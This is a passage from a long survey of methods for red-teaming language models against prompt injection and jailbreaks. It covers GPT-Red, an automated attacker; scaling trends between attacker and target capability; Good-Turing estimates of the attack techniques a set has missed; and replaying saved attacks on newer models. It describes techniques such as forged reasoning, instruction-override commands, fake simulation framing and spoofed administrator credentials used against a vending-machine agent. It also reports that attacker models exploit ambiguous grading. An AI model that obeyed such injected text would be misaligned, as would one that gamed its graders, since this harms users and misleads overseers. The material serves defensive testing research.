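OpenAI tried to solve this problem with GPT-Red, a model trained mainly to write prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. They call this the largest published safety training run. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI considers the model too effective to release, so outside testers cannot run it.

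The attacker trained alongside the models it was attacking, the defenders. A round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, such as finding a document for a user, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider's text could enter, such as a search result, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send out a secret key.
3. The attacker drafts a text for that place, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it.
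4. Automatic checks reject the final version if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that an outsider could not control.
5. The defender meets the final version. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and also completes the user's task. Training then adjusts both models.

The defender has to complete the task because it could otherwise win by refusing to do anything. When the defenders learnt to resist one kind of attack, the attacker's success rate dipped until the attacker found another. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and forged reasoning, the attack that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell studied, appeared late. Wallace and colleagues say their system found it independently. Theory and search therefore produced the same technique at about the same time, which is some reassurance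 that neither result was a fluke.

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks, since it could keep exploiting any weakness it found. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were very robust to different kinds of attack. No single kind of attack works on all of them, so the attacker does better if it first probes each defender for its particular weaknesses.

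To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders, which did not learn in this experiment. They then replayed the attacks found on each defender against the other eight, and many failed to transfer. This clearly shows that the attacker adapted to its opponents, but it is weaker evidence that the attacker used many techniques, because one technique worded differently for each defender might also transfer badly. They rely mostly on reading through the attacks to judge the variety of techniques. Specialised attacks are also less useful to save as a fixed set, because an attack tailored to one model is a weaker test of the next.

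### GPT-Red against people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. They replaced the human contestants' attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, and ran these against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. When it could practise on GPT-5.1, it did much better than the people, and GPT-Red, which could also practise, did best.

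The two results for GPT-5.5 show how much practice alone can add. An ordinary model with the same access could have gained part of GPT-Red's lead over the contestants, and the rest comes from GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but it had trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, so it already had experience with similar targets.

Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, and that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Their comparison could not have detected this, because the competition fixed the scenario, the goal and the place where the attack would go, leaving only the text to write. The participant in the earlier agent contest who changed the strength of the insulin interpreted the task inventively, and a test of this kind does not measure that skill.

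GPT-Red's training rules impose similar limits. During training, it could change only one tool response or a set of unprotected files, so it could not split an attack between two search results. It has also had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. If GPT-Red finds no successful attacks in one of these areas, that is weaker evidence of safety than if it finds none using an injected web page.

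A trial outside the laboratory suggests that GPT-Red's attacks are practical. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent that customers can message. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, having a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. It attached false information that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. The trial covered only one machine, and most attackers would not have a simulation of it.

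### When the target is more capable than the attacker

OpenAI can attack its models with other models of similar ability. Many testers have to use an attacker weaker than the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects attack success. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would act as attackers, and tested them against 29 targets in more than 600 pairs. Each attacker used up to four search methods, including TAP, on 50 harmful requests. An attack on a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked, and each pair's score was that of its best method.

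The study measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their exam scores. The targets' vulnerability fell slowly as their scores approached the best attacker's score of about 62%, then sharply once they passed it.

To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues convert every percentage p into log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, their typical curve is:

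logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79

When the scores are equal, the bracket is zero and the success rate is about 31%. An attacker that scores 62% would succeed about 20% of the time against a target that scores 70%, 7% against one that scores 82%, and 2% against one that scores 90%.

A developer who runs the same search tool on each new model could easily misread these numbers. If the old model scores 70% on the exam and the new one 82%, the curve predicts that the attack success rate will fall from 20% to 7%, which looks like a large gain in security. But if an attacker that also scores 82% becomes available, the predicted rate against the new model rises to 31%. So although an automated search adapts to its target, it still goes out of date if its attacker doesn't improve.

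The curve is only a rough guide. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so exam scores may partly reflect safety training. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their scores, probably because Meta had trained them to be unusually cautious. The 2025 agent contest showed no such clear trend, but it tested prompt injection on leading models, whereas Panfilov and colleagues mostly tested open models, some very small. A trend across such a wide range of capability may be hard to see among leading models alone.

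Panfilov and colleagues also warn that a weak model trained specifically as an attacker may do better than its exam score suggests. GPT-Red shows how much such training can help, though it started from a strong model. The researchers extend the curve to human attackers by assigning people a fixed score of 89.8%, and predict that people will become less effective as models improve. This extension is more speculative because people learn from one another's successes, which the curve doesn't account for.

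### 7,132 attacks against 4,282

Search can produce thousands of successful attacks, which makes a set look thorough. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether so many successes also cover many techniques. They ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They used each attacker's successes to train a small agent to resist prompt injection, then attacked the agent with three methods that neither attacker had used. If the successes covered many techniques, the trained agent should resist these methods well.

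With the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. After reinforcement learning on the larger collection, the most effective of the three new methods still broke the agent on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on the smaller one. He and colleagues also built an attacker of their own, PIPETTE-Red, and repeated everything with a second model and a second kind of training, in which the agent imitates correct behaviour. There were only 40 test tasks, so the results are easier to judge as counts:

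| Model | Attacker | Successful attacks collected | Tasks broken after reinforcement learning | Tasks broken after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
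| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 2,112 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons with RL-Hammer. Two of those three differences were just one or two tasks, and in the fourth comparison PISmith did better by one task. The remaining difference, 19 tasks against 11, is large, but with only 40 tasks it could be partly chance. The study shows that more attacks don't always produce a better defence, but not that they usually produce a worse one.

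He and colleagues think the likely reason is repetition. Both older attackers had some incentive to vary their output, but that incentive was based only on variety in wording. An attacker can satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text while using the same technique each time. Shen and colleagues' edit distance had the same weakness.

To measure techniques instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and condensed the descriptions into a short list of basic techniques. Another model then rated how well the list explained a separate group of attacks, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving or fell after the early part of training. PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique not yet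 on its list, reached about 0.6.

The scores fit the explanation but do not prove it. Nobody has checked the rating model against human judgement, PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, and He and colleagues do not claim that repetition was the only cause. Still, the point also applies to tests, so anyone who builds a set of attacks by search should report the number of techniques in it as well as the number of attacks.

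### Errors that a search learns to exploit

A bad judge lets through some false successes in a contest, but an automated search may steer toward them because it keeps and refines whatever scores well. One of OpenAI's attackers faced a model with instructions never to output certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. The researchers also had to reject jailbreaks that already contained the forbidden material and asked for a translation, since the answer would give the attacker no new information.

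The judge that guides a search matters less than the one that decides the final result. Panfilov and colleagues kept two attackers fixed and changed the judge that guided the search. A more capable judge was better at picking the most promising prompt, but it made little difference to whether any of 25 prompts worked. A tester with limited money can therefore use a cheap judge during the search and spend the savings on checking the apparent successes carefully, including having people read at least a sample.

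### How hard the program looked

In an experiment with an earlier attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that success rose with the number of queries, and rose faster when the attacker could learn from each failure than when its tries were independent. A short trial would therefore understate what a persistent attacker could do.

Two searches allowed nearly the same number of attempts can also give different results. He and colleagues attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with TAP, which allowed up to 250 attempts per task, and with a genetic search, which allowed 248. The genetic search keeps a varied population of attacks and breeds new ones from it, without discarding weak lines early. Both used the same small attacker model and the same judge. TAP broke the agent on 50% of the 40 tasks and the genetic search on 92.5%. A tester who had run only TAP might have concluded half of the tasks were safe.

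A search that stops finding attacks doesn't prove that few are left. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Anyone who saw only GPT-5.5's results could have mistaken the plateau for the limit of what was possible. A report that a search found nothing should therefore state the attacker model, the search method, the number of queries, and what the attacker could see of the target. For example, GPT-Red often saw the probability the target assigned to each word of its reply, which a criminal sending an email would not see.

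## Estimating which kinds of attack a set has missed

A set of 5,000 attacks might use 500 techniques or only five. People and automated attackers both tend to repeat a trick that works, so the number of attacks makes a set look more thorough than it is. This happened in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the late-2025 contest whose scenarios OpenAI reused to test GPT-Red. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. One participant wrote 63 of the successful attacks, all with almost the same text, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With minor changes, the text worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

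The organisers had removed only exact duplicates, so changing a single character was enough to make a new attack. Counting attacks gives the simulation trick 63 times the weight of a trick that appears once. But each adds only one technique to the set's coverage, which is the proportion of techniques usable against a system that are included in the set.

### Labelling attacks by technique

To count techniques, a tester has to label each attack with the technique it uses. People, text-similarity programs and language models can all do this, but they produce different labels.

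People are good at recognising the same trick in very different texts, but they are slow. Liu and colleagues sorted 78 jailbreaks, discussed them and sorted them again, which would not be practical for 272,000 attempts.

Text-similarity programs convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then group the texts whose numbers are close. Unlike edit distance, this can match an attack with a paraphrase of it, but the tester has to choose how close two texts must be to count as a match. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, Dziemian and colleagues linked attacks that scored above 0.8, while *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used 0.9 for an earlier contest. Groups can also grow by chaining. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even when A and C have little in common. Shared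 subject matter can also distort the groups, because two different tricks for opening the same garage door may look more alike than one trick applied to a garage door and a bank transfer. The method is best at finding reused templates. In the Arena data, it found five templates that worked across at least three scenarios and together accounted for 117 attacks.

Language models can read every attempt and describe the trick it used. Dziemian and colleagues had one model tag each attack with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. A program sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and a language model condensed the clusters into a short list, which the researchers checked and finalized at 27 strategies. They then labelled all the attempts, including failures, to show how many times people tried each technique, a count missing from Liu and colleagues' prompts. Success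 rates varied less between techniques than popularity did, ranging from 1.6% for emotional manipulation to 4.3% for forged reasoning.

The labels are broad, though. The average attempt received four, and about half received the label for claiming a legitimate reason for the harmful action, so that label does little to distinguish one attack from another. The researchers' check of the list also doesn't show how accurately a program applied the labels to each attempt.

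### The Good-Turing estimate

Once a tester has labelled each attack by technique, the number of techniques that appear only once gives a clue to how much the set has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, and it goes back to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces the method with that history. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they have not yet recorded.

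Suppose that successful attacks are independent draws from a population that doesn't change, and that technique i accounts for a share pᵢ of it. The chance that n draws all miss technique i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected share of the population that uses unseen techniques is therefore:

p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + …

Nobody knows the shares, so nobody can calculate this sum directly. But the chance of seeing technique i exactly once in n draws is n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all techniques gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by n gives:

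p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻¹ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ⁻¹ + …

This is the same sum with n − 1 in place of n, which makes almost no difference when n is in the hundreds. The tester can count the techniques seen once, so the estimate is:

chance that the next success uses an unseen technique ≈ techniques seen once ÷ number of successes

If a tester has 500 successes and 30 of the techniques appear only once, the estimate is 30/500, or 6%. The intuition is that the tester could set aside each success in turn and check whether its technique appears among the other 499. For 30 of them it would not, so 6% of the time the last attack to arrive would have used a new technique.

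The estimate has some error even when its assumptions hold. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 500 successes, this bound corresponds to a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a true value of 3% or 9% would not be surprising.

The 6% is a share of successes, not of techniques. A common way to estimate the number of missing techniques is to square the number seen once and divide by double the number seen twice. If the 500 successes contain 80 techniques, of which 30 appear once and 15 appear twice, about 900/30 = 30 techniques are missing. The set then covers 80 of about 110 techniques, or 73%, even though it accounts for 94% of successes. Both figures are useful, but a tester who reports "94% coverage" without saying that it refers to successes will mislead people.

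The answer also depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the techniques. The same 500 successes could give any of these results:

| What counts as one technique | Labels seen once | Estimated chance of an unseen technique |
|---|---|---|
| An exact wording, with no two texts alike | 500 | 100% |
| A specific trick | 30 | 6% |
| A broad strategy such as "role play" | 0 | 0% |

The Arena's 27 strategies fall in the bottom row. Even emotional manipulation, the rarest, had about 18 successes, so no strategy appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. The zero results from the labelling, because condensing 1,000 clusters into 27 strategies merges rare tricks into common ones.

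One way to choose the level is to ask what a developer would have to fix. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that a failure could count as new if existing fixes would not prevent it. Under this rule, two attack texts get the same label when one fix stops both, so the labels depend on how good the fix is. Typos often got known jailbreaks past GPT-3.5's apparent safeguard of November 2023, so a misspelt copy would count as a new technique. This correctly describes what an attacker needs to do to get past such a safeguard, though the label may seem odd.

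### Testing software as a search for species

Software testers face a similar problem when they use fuzzing, in which a program feeds millions of semi-random inputs to another program to see whether it crashes. If nothing has crashed after a day, the tester has to decide whether to continue. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed treating each input as an animal and the path it takes through the code as its species.

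In one example, he ran a popular fuzzer on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate fell to about 8 in 10 million. Böhme counted a crash as a new species even if it occurred on a familiar path, so this figure was also an upper limit on the estimated chance that the next input would cause an undiscovered crash.

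*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that two inputs can belong to the same species even if only one of them exposes an error. Similarly, a model may resist a technique as it is worded in the set but be vulnerable to the same technique in another wording. Good-Turing counts that technique as seen, so its estimate of what the set has missed does not include the wording that works.

The Good-Turing estimate needs adjusting when one test can have several labels, as the Arena attacks do. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the hundredth test enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate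 is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. In the attack example, if the 30 techniques seen once came from only 18 attacks, the estimate should be 18/500, or 3.6%.

Li and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems before release. A tester who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky run, so their method gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester checks. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing bound, even one that made no allowance for repeated checking.

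The method assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from the tasks the system will meet after release. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary users, whose past requests are a fair guide to their future ones, but much less so for attackers. The method has also been extended to tests drawn from a different mix of tasks.

### When attackers or the target change

Böhme states that his estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Estimates from an attack set have the same limit. If 500 successes come from English-speaking contestants who could type into one web page, the 6% applies to the next success by someone like them, not to one by a criminal who can split an attack over several emails. Some formulas are more accurate than Good-Turing, such as the less biased one in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), but they still can't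 estimate what another population of attackers would do.

Reusing techniques breaks the assumption that draws are independent. Suppose the inventors of the 30 rare techniques each use theirs once more and succeed. No technique now appears only once, so the estimate drops from 6% to zero, although nobody has learnt anything about the techniques still missing. Such repetition is likely in contests. In the Arena, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. A tester can reduce the problem by treating each participant as one draw and applying Lee and Böhme's correction. The estimate is then the share of participants who used at least one technique that nobody else did.

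Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. In fuzzing, many programs keep the inputs that reached new code and build further inputs from them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of finding a particular error then rises during the search, whereas the standard method assumes that it stays the same. The change can be abrupt. Ten minutes into the run on Böhme's image library, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the code, and a related formula predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%. By the second day, similar predictions were accurate to within about a percentage point. The position of a person who has just had a new idea for an attack is more like the fuzzer's at ten minutes, when the prediction was too low.

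A change of target can make the estimate even more inaccurate. Suppose that 94 of every 100 successes against an old model use techniques in the set and 6 use techniques outside it. The developer then trains a new model on the set. This stops 95% of the attacks that use techniques in the set, but none of the others. Of the original 100 successes, 4.7 that use techniques in the set would still work, as would all 6 of the others. The new model is far safer, but 56% of the successes against it now use techniques that the set lacks. The tester's estimate of 6%, which was right for the old model, is about nine times too low for the new one. The gap is larger still if the new model has abilities that make further techniques possible.

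A Good-Turing estimate is therefore most useful as a warning that a set is incomplete. If 40% of the successes in a set use a technique that appears only once in it, the tester should keep collecting. A low estimate shows only that the same people, attacking the same models in the same way, were unlikely to produce a new technique on their next success.

### *Adversarial Déjà Vu*

New jailbreaks may be mostly recombinations of skills from earlier ones, as Dabas, Huynh and colleagues propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. A skill is a small tactic, such as presenting a harmful request as academic research. If the proposal is right, a tester with a complete list of skills from past attacks would already have most of the tactics that future attacks will use.

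Researchers took attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from them, merged those that overlapped, and had language models describe each remaining one, which produced a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, or primitives. To test the method, the researchers built a dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and tried to express the skills in later attacks as weighted mixtures of its entries.

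According to the *Adversarial Déjà Vu* project page, explaining a later skill took only about five to seven dictionary entries on average. An explainability score rates how well the chosen entries account for the new skill. The score rose as the dictionary covered more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. Dabas and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new, but it could also mean that the method had reached its own limit. The page gives no scale for the score, so it is hard to tell how good 4.3 to 4.4 is.

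There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The papers end in November 2024, so the "later" attacks come from at most three and a half months after the cut-off. Researchers also build on each other's work, so published attacks are more likely to share parts than attacks by people who never publish. Finally, an old skill under a new name would need only one entry to describe it, but the later skills needed five to seven. A mixture of six old skills may therefore describe something new.

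The larger problem is that the researchers chose the entries after seeing the attack. A tester who has only the dictionary has to choose them beforehand, and there are about 5 trillion ways to pick six entries from 397. A million tests would try one in five million of them. The dictionary could therefore describe a new attack well without helping a tester find it. A useful control would be to use the dictionary to explain texts that are not attacks, such as advertisements or letters of complaint. If those scored nearly as well, the entries would be too general for the result to mean much.

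A tester may not need the exact combination, though. FAR.AI's random combinations of published building blocks produced many jailbreaks that worked on weaker models, without anybody predicting a particular attack. Dabas and colleagues also have better evidence than the reconstructions, because it doesn't depend on describing an attack after the fact. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, on varied combinations of the primitives. The models became more resistant to attacks they had not trained on, including some spread over several turns of conversation, and covering more skills helped in a way that adding data alone did not. Old skills therefore contain useful information about unfamiliar attacks, at least for small models and attacks from the research literature, but this doesn't show that a model which passes a test built from the dictionary would resist next year's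 attacks.

### Forged reasoning, 2025–2026

Forged reasoning, in which an attacker's text imitates the model's own thinking and approves the harmful action, appears in enough records to show what an old set could have revealed. Contestants, theorists and an automated attacker all arrived at it:

| Date | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Among the most common strategies |
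| Late 2025 | Dziemian and colleagues | Highest success rate of 27 strategies, 4.3% of 13,878 attempts |
| March 2026 | *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* | 17–52% success on three GPT-5 models, over 80% on three others |
| July 2026 | Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% |

The 2025 contest paper calls forged reasoning "Faux Reasoning" and prints an example that worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent in the example was a shopping assistant that knew its user was 14 and was supposed to refuse to buy a gun. A year later, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* described forged reasoning as novel, as did Wallace and colleagues, but it had already been on public record for months.

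Its first place in the Arena could be due to chance. The next two strategies succeeded 4.1% and 4.0% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 points is within the range of chance for samples of this size. Dziemian and colleagues had also switched off step-by-step reasoning in ten of the 13 models, and they caution that the strategy might work differently with reasoning on. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* largely settles that question because it tested the strategy on reasoning models. Ordinary jailbreaks succeeded against those models at most 4% of the time.

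A tester who built a set from the spring 2025 contest and labelled the attacks by technique would have listed forged reasoning. Because that technique was common, it would not have raised the Good-Turing estimate of what the set had missed, which depends on how many techniques appear only once. Whether the set would have exposed the weakness in GPT-5.1, a model from later that year, depends on how the tester used the set.

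Replaying the saved texts might have understated the problem. When Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell rewrote their forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target model's typical style of reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. A text that imitated Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April could therefore fail on GPT-5.1 because it imitated the wrong model's style. The loss can be small. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful Arena attacks on other models, forged reasoning worked 27% of the time, compared with about 30% for the best strategies. They suspect that differences in how models format their reasoning explain the gap.

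A tester who instead took the label and wrote new forgeries in GPT-5.1's own style would probably have found a serious weakness. The 5.2% figure comes from attacks that GPT-Red wrote, and a person's attacks might have been weaker, but a model that resists only about one attack in twenty is probably vulnerable to less skilful attackers too. The record contained the idea needed to find this weakness, but a tester would have had to adapt the technique rather than replay the recorded text.

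The old attacks reveal much less about GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, and it resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 Arena set. One attack appeared to succeed, but that was a grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and could practise on the model, some still succeeded, at a rate below 4%.

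## Replaying old attacks on a newer model

A replay runs saved attacks, word for word, on a model other than the one they first worked on. It takes few resources, and other testers can repeat it. But the score depends heavily on which models the attacks first worked on and on what developers have done since.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, March 2026

After the Arena contest, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on 15 models: the 13 from the contest, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 with step-by-step reasoning switched off. For four models that cannot read images, they left out the scenarios with screenshots and ran the remaining 2,449 attacks. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

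Attacks transferred well from robust models to vulnerable ones, but poorly in the other direction. Participants had rarely beaten Opus 4.5, so only 44 of the attacks came from successes against it. These worked 44–81% of the time on every other model. Another 276 came from successes against Qwen3 VL. None of them worked on Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they worked 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

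Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Selection alone could produce much the same pattern, because only strong attacks beat strong models, and those attacks will usually beat weak models too. The contest may also have exaggerated transfer, since participants who had beaten one model could adapt their attacks to others. The sample of 44 attacks is also small, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points.

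The 2.5% for Opus 4.5 is an average over groups of attacks that performed very differently:

| Model the attacks first beat | Attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% for each model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% |
| Opus 4.5 itself | 44 | At least 50% |
| All 13 models | 2,679 | 2.5% |

None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, but more than 10% of those collected from Sonnet 4.5 did. The full set is weighted towards attacks from weak models, with 70% coming from seven models, none of them made by Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. The rates in the table imply that if all 13 models had supplied equal numbers of attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.5 would have been at least 4.8%, almost twice the published figure.

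The table also shows that the set includes attacks that had already beaten the model under test. Dziemian and colleagues kept these so that every model faced the same set. The 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 make up less than 2% of the set but about a third of the successes against that model, and without them its score would be 1.7% or lower. This matters when a tester compares a contest model with its successor, because none of the attacks in the set were found on the successor. The effect is small for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 16%. Removing the 344 attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro would lower the older model's score only to about 44%, if half of those attacks worked when rerun, so Gemini 3 Pro did resist the attacks in the set better.

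Many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had worked on in the contest. The rerun success rate was 50% or more for the Claude and GPT models, and similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Testers should therefore compare the attacks' success rate on a newer model with the rerun rate on its predecessor, not with 100%.

Anyone can download a sample of the Arena's attacks, but it is a poor test for most commercial models. The organisers published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). Those failures made the attacks safe to release, but a tester who runs the sample on one of those closed models will therefore get a score near zero, and will probably get a similar score on its successor.

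### Keeping the rest of the test the same

A replay compares two models fairly only if the judge and the number of attempts stay the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in several ways. Attacks that used less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that matched keywords, but 2.7% according to a language model with a scoring guide. Keyword judges usually look for stock phrases of refusal in English, so a refusal or a muddled answer in another language can pass as a success. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

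A tester who wants to switch to a better judge can save the old model's replies and score them again with the new judge. Otherwise, if the new judge is stricter about what counts as a successful attack, it could make the new model look safer than the old one even if the two models behave the same.

The number of attempts can matter even more. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. The 2.5% from the Arena replay comes from running each attack once. Dziemian and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs and warn that single runs can be unreliable.

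Testers should also record which filters were running alongside the model. Many companies use separate filters to screen a model's inputs or outputs, and the Arena's organisers asked vendors to switch these off. If a tester later replays the attacks on a new model with its filters on, a fall in the success rate could come entirely from the filters. The product's users would still benefit, but the result would not show that the model had improved.

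### Old attacks and new ones on the same target

Several teams have measured what a replay misses by running old and new attacks against the same target.

CAISI tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. The model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them worked only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random part of the office tasks and testing them on the rest. The strongest new one worked 81% of the time.

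This result is convincing because the 81% was measured on fresh tasks, so the attackers could not have tailored their texts to them. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. A tester who had stopped after the replay would have reported a large improvement and missed a serious weakness. The improvement may still be real, since the older Sonnet might have done even worse against the new attacks. Checking this would require running them on that model too.

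In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic search and a contest with more than 500 participants, and chose the automated method most likely to work on each defence. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the 12. Spotlighting, which marks some of the text so that the model can tell trusted instructions from outside material, let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the attacks from the genetic search. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

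These attackers had advantages that many criminals lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when attacking filters, they could see how confident the filter was that a text was malicious. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. However, the results from their contest's human participants suggest that success does not depend entirely on such advantages. On a selected group of scenarios, the fixed attack never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants, with only limited feedback, collectively succeeded in all of them.

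*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a smaller gap. The researchers tested seven defences on the small model Qwen3-4B. The most successful attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% among fixed attacks and 41.8% among adaptive ones. On another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps may be too large, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 that they had picked as vulnerable. On the other hand, a better search might have found more successful adaptive attacks. The defence MetaSecAlign let through at most half of the attacks here but 96% in tests by Nasr and colleagues, who used different models and searches, so the result of an adaptive test also depends on its set-up.

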